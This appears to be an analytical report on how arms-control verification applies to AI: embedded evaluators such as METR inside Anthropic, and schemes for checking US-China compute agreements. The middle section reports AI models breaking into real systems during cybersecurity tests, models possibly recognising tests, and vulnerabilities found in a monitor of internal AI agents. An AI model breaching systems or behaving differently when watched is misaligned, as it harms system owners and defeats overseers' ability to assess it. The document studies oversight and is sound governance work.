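where *S* is the most it can stand to lose if the deal ends, *G* is what the new weapons would be worth to it, and *k* is the cost of trying to build them.

With made-up values of 0.2 for λ, 60 for *G*, 2 for *k* and 20 for *S*, cheating is worth 10. To deter it, the rival must notice at least 37.5 per cent of failed attempts to cheat. If spies and satellites would notice only 20 per cent, the two states need inspections.

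Coe and Vaynman add an upper limit to the earlier audit-centre formula, which suggested that better detection always helps. Suppose that once inspectors could detect more than 30 per cent of attempts to cheat, they would also have learned enough for their own government to prefer attacking to keeping the deal. Deterring cheating takes a detection rate of at least 37.5 per cent in this example, so any inspections good enough to deter it would reveal too much to be safe. If better-designed inspections raised the safe limit to 50 per cent, any rate from 37.5 to 50 per cent would work. If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

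In the INF negotiations, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. The two sides settled on fewer sites, and the Americans designed a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a plant was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

Between the wars, the great powers never found an acceptable way to verify limits on armies or aircraft. Spying alone was not enough, because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could quickly be put to military use. Britain resisted inspections partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. If France had found out, it would have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

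In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that protected him and concealed his weapons programmes. American officials took this as a sign that he was hiding weapons. But Saddam had suspended the programmes by 1996, although he hoped to resume them later. He feared that inspectors would help the United States overthrow him, which was reasonable because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. A state may therefore refuse inspectors whether or not it is hiding weapons, so a refusal is weak evidence of guilt.

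Coe and Vaynman's theory is hard to test because a government that wants to keep its weapons can always say that inspections would endanger it. Their case is strongest where they can draw on private government records, such as British cabinet papers and recordings of Saddam's meetings. Other scholars say arms control is rare because of domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home can block a deal mainly because the inspections that would satisfy them are too dangerous for the other side to accept.

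### A network without a treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty avoids much of this problem because sensors can detect a nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away. Its monitoring network detects shock waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, as well as radioactive particles. A country that hosts a station reveals almost nothing about its own forces.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because it lacks ratification from nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia. Its members still built a network to detect nuclear tests, at a cost of about $1 billion, and spend roughly $130 million a year on the organisation that runs it. About nine in ten of the 337 planned stations and laboratories are working. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests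 between 2006 and 2017.

This is an encouraging precedent for building shared monitoring before rivals have agreed on binding rules. The data have other uses, such as tsunami warnings, which probably helps by giving governments a reason to keep paying for the network. But the network can only detect tests, and members cannot demand an inspection of a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect. North Korea, which never signed the treaty, kept testing even though each test was detected.

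### Iran and the automatic return of sanctions

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 had both close inspection and a ready-made penalty. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent needed for a bomb, in return for relief from sanctions. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) eventually spent a combined 3,000 or so days a year in the country. The agency estimated that checking the deal added about €9 million a year to its expenses. Inspectors watched reactors and enrichment plants closely, but the deal gave them no routine access to military bases. Coe and Vaynman think demanding such access might have made the deal impossible, since the visits could have revealed targets for the United States to bomb.

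Iran's friends on the Security Council could normally veto sanctions against it, but they could not veto the nuclear deal's penalty, known as snapback. The United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* describes the procedure. Any party to the deal could notify the council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto the resolution to do so.

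The Iran nuclear deal had no penalty for the United States to match the one it set for Iran. The United States left in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, and restored its own sanctions. Iran could respond only by breaking the deal's limits, and by February 2021 it had stopped carrying out its nuclear commitments. A penalty that applies to only one party may make that party's promise more credible, but it doesn't give the other party a reason to stay.

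In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran suspended inspections. In August Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, the procedure for restoring UN sanctions. Asianet Newsable's *Iran Sanctions Set to Return as UN Confirms Nuclear Inspections Resume* reports that Russia and China tried to delay it but lost by nine votes to four. The sanctions returned on 27 September. The procedure worked as designed, but its effect was modest, partly because American sanctions had already done much of the economic damage. Iran's currency fell from 1.06 million to 1.13 million rials to the dollar, according to The American Conservative's *'Snapback' Sanctions Imposed on Iran*.

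Russia and China have since denied that the sanctions are legally in force and obstructed the committee that oversees them. An automatic trigger can settle whether a penalty is due, but governments still have to impose it. Snapback also works only once. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, the first such referral in 20 years, but observers saw the step as largely symbolic because Russia and China could veto any new sanctions, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*.

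Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that inspectors have still not returned to Iran's bombed nuclear sites. Nobody outside Iran can verify what has happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. According to Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*, Iran's envoy to the IAEA has asked whether inspectors' findings could guide new strikes. Western governments accuse Iran of stonewalling and say that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out. Iran has reason to fear attack because it has been at war with the United States since February 2026, but that fear could also be an excuse for hiding the uranium.

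### Do treaties change behaviour?

Governments keep most of the treaties they sign, and some scholars conclude from this that penalties matter little. Downs and colleagues object that governments choose which treaties to sign. They compare this to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes after its rehearsals are cut because it has switched to easier music. The proper test is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

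Deeper treaties should need heavier punishment for cheating, and Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The countries can sustain a 5 per cent cut if each threatens to punish cheating for two periods. No threat, even of permanent punishment, can sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal.

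Many arms treaties look shallow by this standard. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers at roughly what each side had or was already building. The second would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The INF and START treaties required real cuts, but Downs and colleagues discount them because the Soviet political system was being transformed. This may be fair, but setting aside the clearest counterexamples makes their theory difficult to refute.

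The best-known statistical dispute is about Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, which limits currency restrictions. Beth Simmons had estimated that accepting it made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, noticed that much of the change came before states signed. The share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent over roughly the preceding four years, partly because the Fund urged states to sign only once they were ready. Von Stein then corrected for unmeasured differences between signatories and other states, such as political will, and found that the treaty itself constrained states little.

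Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain states. A government that expects to keep its word is more likely to sign, and once it has signed, breaking its word when conditions change would damage its reputation. It may also start complying early because it plans to sign, in which case some of the change before signing is also an effect of the treaty. They put von Stein's estimate at 13 points and traced most of the gap to other statistical choices. With those choices held constant, correcting for selection lowered the estimate only from 13.7 to 9.8 points in the first year after a state's last restriction. Comparing signatories with similar non-signatories gave results close to Simmons's original ones.

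Simmons and Hopkins make the stronger case that screening and constraint can coexist, but the estimated size of the constraint depends on the method. Currency rules are also very different from rules on weapons that could decide a war.

The arms agreements support the selection argument only in part. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, so the Biological Weapons Convention required little of it. Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* notes that Britain could no longer afford the naval race in 1922, and argues that AI agreements will likewise come only after a crisis or a ruinous race has changed what governments want. But the Soviet Union joined the biological convention without intending to comply, and there were no inspections to screen it out.

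### What carries over to AI

For inspectors, a large data centre is the closest equivalent in AI to a battleship. Computing power is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", a phrase quoted in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Mauricio Baker's argument that checking AI agreements could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones if governments focus on chips and prepare early.

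AI treaties face the same problem as the naval treaty, whose limits took eight years to be extended to cruisers. Most proposed AI treaties would regulate models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, and the suggested limits range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. Developers could get around the limit by training more efficiently, or by using more computing power after training, when the model is answering questions. Scholefield and colleagues report proposals to revise the limit every year or even every couple of months.

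INF-style inspections also look worth copying because they were designed to answer one narrow question, but inspectors need something definite to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can check against objective standards. No comparable test can yet show that an AI system will not behave dangerously. Chips are easier to count than software, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that, unlike nuclear material, they emit no radiation for border guards to detect.

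The arms control practice of scrapping weapons in front of inspectors transfers badly to AI. Inspectors who watched a missile being cut up knew it was gone, but a developer can delete a model's weights while inspectors watch and keep a copy on a few hard drives. A treaty could still limit the computing power available to run the copy, though such a limit becomes less reassuring as models need less computing power.

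Private ownership of AI companies could help or hinder inspections. Missile factories were often private too, but they worked for governments. AI companies sell to millions of customers, and their data centres hold those customers' data as well as the companies' own secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer at civilian firms that play no part in national security, but fewer leading AI developers fit that description as armies and intelligence agencies adopt their models. When the same chips serve both hospitals and military planners, an inspector checking one use may learn about the other.

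Time may be the greatest difference between arms control and AI governance. A navy that discovered a rival's secret battleship had years to respond. In Gan's model of an AI pause, the country behind needs 12 months to catch up, but would need only 4.4 if it had as much computing power as the leader. Deterring that country would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This estimate leaves out the danger of letting a rival look that closely, because Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses.

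## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to admit outside evaluators by invitation, whereas arms inspectors usually have a right of access under a treaty. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to the company.

He wanted the evaluators to verify that a company follows its own safety practices and commitments, and to report incidents. They would also help assess whether AI systems pursue the aims their developers intended (alignment), and would examine the training process as well as the finished models. The Indian Express quotes him as saying they could check a company's claims "at the level of nuts and bolts". They would have desks, badges, laptops and much the same permissions as the company's own risk assessment staff.

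### What Anthropic put in place

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six employees of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, had started working inside the company. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they can use most of what Anthropic's risk assessment teams use, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR keeps the six apart from its other staff, so that even colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work.

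Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, though a source said Anthropic had recently become more open.

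Anthropic is building three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only organisation in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In November Amodei wrote that work with embedded evaluators had begun. thezvi replied that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving the full employee-like access it had promised, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide.

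OpenAI's Sam Altman had made a matching promise in September, and a month later UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* still described it as a promise. METR's *Updates* does record a shorter exercise, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities, as a METR employee had at Anthropic in March.

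Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from agents that developers use internally. The study covered one month. Google and Meta have since signed the White House Accord, which calls for an external auditor but does not require the auditor to work inside the company.

### What the arrangement costs

Setting up six workplaces is a sunk cost far too small to show whether a company is sincere. The time staff spend answering evaluators' questions is an installment cost, which Anthropic can avoid if it stops cooperating.

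The exposure of secrets is more serious. Evaluators still know what they have read after a company revokes their access, so this cost is partly sunk by the time a company changes its mind. The size of the cost also depends on the evaluator's security. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses.

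A company that breaks its own rules risks more by inviting outside evaluators than a company that follows its rules, because the evaluators may expose its misconduct as well as its methods. Inviting them could therefore be evidence that a company follows its rules, but only if the evaluators can find misconduct and are free to report it. An insincere company would look for evaluators who can't find misconduct and aren't free to report it.

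Expelling the evaluators would damage Anthropic's reputation, and the prospect of that damage ties its hands. The size of the damage also limits what the evaluators can deter. In the earlier audit-centre example, a cheat stood to gain 10 and faced an expected penalty of 14 when inspectors caught 70 per cent of breaches. If a company in that position could expel its evaluators first, lose 6 in reputation, and commit the breach without anybody else noticing, it would come out ahead by 4. However good the evaluators were, they would deter the breach only if expelling them meant a loss of at least 10.

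A company could get the same result less visibly by inviting the evaluators to fewer meetings, answering them more slowly or labeling more documents as architecture. METR has the right to complain about redactions, which offers some protection, but it can't complain about documents it doesn't know exist.

### What outsiders have found so far

METR's published reviews of Anthropic come from projects that began before the embedded arrangement. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the internal version of a report that Anthropic wrote about itself in August. In the public version, *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment running through a model's behaviour.

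The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of a catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

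No reader of the public report could have discovered that last point. But the reviewers were still working from Anthropic's own account. They could find weak arguments in it, but would have had trouble finding an incident that the company had overlooked or left out. Embedded evaluators should be better at finding such incidents. They still can't establish how a model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it, and Anthropic acknowledges in its report that its models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

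Preparing records for an outside evaluator can lead a company to find incidents it had missed. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

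METR had much deeper access for two reports it published on 5 November. It analysed about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates" how much AI development was accelerating inside the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

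METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence METR had found most informative. In a defence reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speedup would give others a roadmap for going faster.

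Anthropic had the right to veto the October review but removed nothing from it. Far more was removed from the November assessment, probably because METR had seen far more information worth withholding. Formal publication rights are therefore a poor guide to how much the public will learn.

Redaction on this scale prevents much of what Cotra (2026) calls for in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify, so evaluators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outside scientists could then judge the evaluators as well as the company, but after the November redactions they mostly have to take METR's judgement on trust.

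### Whether an evaluator can stop anything

METR can publish and persuade, but it can't block a model. It has had some success with persuasion. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, then issued an updated review, expecting Anthropic to revise the public text.

The November findings had less visible effect. Days after METR published them, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for accelerating AI research. thezvi argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that nobody who had read METR's report could say this with confidence. Anthropic has some room to disagree because METR's main estimate was for a different, unreleased model, though thezvi considers the two reasonably close. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that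 Cotra took METR's findings and Anthropic's policy to mean the company had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Anthropic sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. It updated the threshold for automated research in its August report. An outside evaluator working inside the company can tell the public that Anthropic is misreading its own rule, but Anthropic can respond by changing the rule.

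### Who chooses the evaluator and who pays

Anthropic chose METR as an outside evaluator. Anthropic says that evaluators must hold no stake in the company and must not depend on it for money or operations. METR relies on donations and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It takes no payment for evaluations but accepts free use of companies' models.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Free use of models is worth a lot of money, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through the research organisation RAND, to the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former head, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic.

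None of this shows that METR has softened a finding, and its published criticisms of Anthropic are fairly good evidence that it hasn't. Friendship could still influence which questions evaluators ask, or whether they doubt an answer that looks innocent. A second evaluator with different funders and friends would help.

Gyges also doubts that an organisation of about 35 people can watch a company with thousands. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs similarly argues that six evaluators with an employee's access will each receive as many documents as an employee does and spend most of their time keeping up.

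Even so, most evaluators get less than this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that evaluators often have little time and limited access to models and information. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, so a company can still largely decide what counts as appropriate.

### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei's precedent is the government supervisor who works inside a large bank. Anthropic concedes that the parallel is imperfect, and the differences are large.

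| | US federal bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects them | The government | The company |
| Who pays | The agency, in some cases from compulsory fees on banks | METR's donors |
| Right to information | Set by law | Set by agreement |
| Findings | Mostly confidential | Public, with redactions |
| Power over the company | Orders, fines, removal of executives | Publicity |

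US law lets federal examiners investigate all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and it makes obstructing them a crime. Gyges writes that bank regulators will send employees to prison, though this requires a prosecutor and a court. METR cannot compel an AI company's employees to answer questions.

Bank supervision suggests that who pays an evaluator may matter less than who chooses it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets most of its funding from fees it charges them. This would look like a serious conflict of interest if a bank could dismiss its examiners or refuse to pay.

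METR has one advantage over bank examiners in that it can speak publicly, but unlike them it cannot order a company to make changes. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors had identified many of its weaknesses but had not made it fix them in time. Depositors did not know about these warnings because supervisory findings are secret.

### A check or a credential

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. This view is persuasive for promises about definite events, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before building with a new model. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it observes the wait, but an evaluator with access to its internal tools probably could. In the terms of the audit example, *q* would rise from almost zero to a substantial value.

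METR's November reports contradicted Anthropic's own account while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Gyges therefore seems too harsh in thinking that placing outside evaluators inside AI companies is such a weak arrangement that it looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The criticism is stronger for broad promises, such as keeping catastrophic risk low, because evaluators must judge evidence that others cannot see against a standard the company can revise. Evaluators may make the public more confident in both broad and definite promises, although they can properly check only the definite ones.

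Amodei seems to accept part of this, since he now wants legislation to require embedded evaluators. If a company could not legally expel them, what they can deter would no longer be limited by how much expelling them would hurt the company.

### What a foreign government could learn

A Chinese official who read METR's November reports would learn that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, that it had unreleased models stronger than its public ones, and that METR saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further acceleration. This information is valuable but hardly reassuring. The official would learn little about military uses of AI, because customer data is off limits to the evaluators, who presumably can't see what a government agency does with Claude.

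The findings also come late. METR published its judgement on the models of 15 July just over 16 weeks after that date. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, embedded evaluators help by shortening the time a developer can race unseen. If a developer doubles its speed, it can make as much progress in 16 weeks as it used to make in 32.

Beijing would probably believe METR's criticisms more readily than its praise, since an American nonprofit with friends at the company has little reason to invent failings. Beijing would want to see the evidence behind a favourable finding. But McCandlish's worry about handing others a roadmap applies most to a foreign rival, so Beijing is likely to see less of that evidence than any other government, even though it needs the most convincing.

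## Shared systems for verifying AI agreements between states

The Chinese government would have less need to see an American company's secret evidence if a machine that both governments trusted could check it and report only whether the company had followed an agreed rule. As Lawfare explains, one party runs an agreed program on its private data, and the other can be sure the result is genuine without seeing the data. Several groups have worked out how states could check an AI agreement this way, but many of the parts are still unbuilt or untested.

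### Four ways to cheat

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody will deploy a powerful model widely until it has passed certain tests. Each would declare its large data centres and what it had run in them. Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, identify four ways to cheat on such an agreement. A state could lie about what it had run in a declared data centre. It could truthfully declare something the agreement forbids and hope nobody noticed. It could run extra work in a declared data centre without reporting it, or hide a whole data centre.

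A state that wants to cheat will choose the method its rival is least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 90 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of hidden data centres, the chance of detection that matters for deterrence (*q* in the audit example) is about 20 per cent, and better checks on declarations would not raise it.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements. The proposals focus more on supervising known data centres than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models come to need less computing power.

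### Counting chips and looking for hidden ones

Inspectors could account for new AI chips by following them from the factory to a registered data centre and checking a random sample later. This would be possible because there are so few suppliers. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. The inspections would reveal where a country's chips are and who owns them, which Baker and colleagues consider less sensitive than what the chips are doing. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

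Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think investigators could trace many of the others, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. But knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large and visible ones, accounts for 15 per cent of the chips.

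Satellites can find the largest data centres. One with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. A data centre with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of chillers as hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. One program that searched satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below.

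These results assume that nobody is trying to hide sites. If a state is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger ones would be hard to hide.

States need much better detection of hidden sites to verify a strict training limit than a loose one. A site with 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed would take about three days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in one draft treaty, and about eight years to perform 10²⁷, the limit in two other proposals.

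### Watching known chips

Some leading chips already have security features that could help with verification. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting with unapproved system software. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. With both, a chip could sign a record of the code and data it used to produce each result.

This would give the clearest view of what a chip had done, but only if the chip's security could be trusted. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody can check the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A government would therefore struggle to rule out a hidden flaw in chips its rival had designed.

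Accidental flaws are common too. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security features of this kind. Engineers usually can't repair flaws in the hardware itself after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Even if both sides accepted new features, Harack and colleagues expect that chips containing them would take several years to make up a meaningful share of those in use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the hardware tools treaties need most, such as meters built into chips and remote off-switches, are still in research and development.

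Separate monitoring devices would avoid some of these problems, because both sides could design them together and add them to existing data centres. A network tap, for example, copies data passing between chips or servers so analysts can compare it with what the owner declared. Harack and colleagues think states could design, build and install such devices in as little as several months of focused work.

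Baker and colleagues are more cautious, warning that capturing all traffic between chips would mean redesigning some of the most advanced equipment in the data centre and might require millions of taps. Taps placed further from the chips would be easier to install but would capture less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would capture the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI chips for later checking, but so far it offers only a schematic design.

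Sensors could also measure the chips' electricity use, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. If a data centre used much more power than its declared work required, it might be doing something else as well. But if sensors could measure computing only to within 5 per cent, a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 5,000. An operator could also disguise one kind of work as another. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites recordings of the current drawn by an Nvidia chip, with training runs hidden inside what its owner had declared as ordinary use of a model.

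### Re-running a sample of the work

The most direct check on a declaration is to do some of the work again and see whether the results match. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, combines this with network taps:

1. Taps record the traffic inside a data centre. The owner keeps the records, and its rival receives only a hash of each one, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the record.
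2. Later, the rival chooses some of the records at random.
3. The owner loads those records into a sealed computing facility, which checks them against the hashes and runs the work again.
4. The facility releases only what both sides agreed it would, such as whether the results matched.

The rival cannot read a record from its hash, and the owner cannot swap in an innocent record after learning which one the rival has chosen. Sampling also keeps the work manageable. If one record in 1,000 is false, a random sample of 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. The sample would probably miss a single false record among a million, so the method is suited to detecting large, sustained violations.

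Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For $120 billion worth of chips, those limits would be $12 billion and $1.2 billion. He also wants the equipment to use existing parts and be installed within weeks or months. Nobody has shown that a working system could meet these design targets.

The plans differ on where the re-running should happen. Harack and colleagues favour a neutral data centre that the rivals would build and guard together, much like the one Scher and Thiergart describe. Cankaya's plan puts the sealed rooms at the site under inspection, and confidential data never leaves that site, even in encrypted form. Baker and colleagues suggest that the rival could supply and secure the chips while the owner controlled everything that left the building. This arrangement would ease the owner's worries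 about theft and the rival's worries about rigged machines.

But the rival's chips may not behave exactly like the owner's. One expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that simulating an AI chip on other hardware costs about 10,000 times as much as running the real one. Cankaya proposes having several simple devices from different manufacturers check the same data, so that a cheater would have to corrupt all of them.

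A verification system will produce false alarms even when nobody is cheating. Stray radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and testing software can misjudge an unusual case. Cankaya expects a system to screen millions of pieces of work a day, so even one false alarm per million would mean several every day. If both governments got used to dismissing these as glitches, a cheat could hide a real violation among them. If they treated each one as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse. The governments would need to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, including when the owner must reveal more.

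### Inspectors, whistleblowers and spies

Inspectors need less new technology. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), combines continuous checks at declared sites with the power to shut chips down. If inspectors could not establish that chips were being used within the rules, the owner would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. This fallback is crude but reliable, though a country would give up a lot by accepting it. Inspectors could also guard the monitoring equipment, for example by checking that nobody had rewired a tap.

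Inspectors might see more than they are supposed to, and this transparency problem has blocked many arms agreements. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment now, so that it will be safer to admit inspectors later.

Employees are another source of evidence. The papers describing OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, and Baker and colleagues argue that groups of this size would find it hard to keep a violation secret. They suggest regular meetings between staff and foreign verifiers, anonymous reporting and financial rewards. A whistleblower programme would be cheap and quick to set up, but it would depend on governments protecting the people who exposed them, since an engineer who told a rival power about a secret government project could face prison. The programme would also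 become less useful as AI took over more of the work and fewer people needed to know about a project.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission. Their findings are harder to use in public, because releasing the evidence may reveal how the agencies got it, and other countries may not believe an accusation made without evidence.

Baker and colleagues think that six methods (on-chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence) could each eventually address all four kinds of cheating. If three independent methods each caught half of all violations, together they would catch 87.5 per cent. But real methods may miss the same violations. For example, a small military data centre with carefully chosen staff and smuggled chips could escape satellites, whistleblowers and the chip register.

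The comparison below draws mainly on the assessments by Baker and colleagues and Harack and colleagues.

| Method | When states could use it | Main expense | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Soon for new chips, later for old ones | Tracking and spot checks | Locations and owners of chips |
| On-chip features | Now in a weak form; new designs would take years | Possibly replacing millions of chips | Chip designs, and models and data if security fails |
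| Network taps | Months at the earliest; longer for the strongest versions | Up to one device per chip | Models and data, if the taps leak |
| Power and other sensors | After more research | From one device per server rack to one per chip | Patterns of use |
| Re-running samples | Once states have a facility they trust | Building and guarding it | Models, data and code, if the facility leaks |
| Inspectors | As soon as states admit them | Staff and escorts | Site layouts and nearby activities |
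| Whistleblowers and interviews | As soon as states allow them | Relatively little | Whatever the staff know |
| Intelligence | Now | Existing agencies | The spying state's sources |

### How close states are to a working system

Harack and colleagues conclude that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited verification of AI weapons. They reached these conclusions while assuming that developers would be able to train large models across many small data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten's findings about small sites are especially troubling because Harack and colleagues rely partly on satellites and spies to discover undeclared sites.

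Funding so far has been small. Baker and colleagues found one set of research grants worth $4.1 million in 2024 and another programme expected to provide $2 million to $10 million. The test-ban treaty's monitoring network, by comparison, cost about $1 billion.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments could turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims. Chinese and Western researchers published the joint paper through the Safe AI Forum on 24 November 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. It discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspectors seem to fit the first, cryptographic records the second, and monitoring equipment the third.

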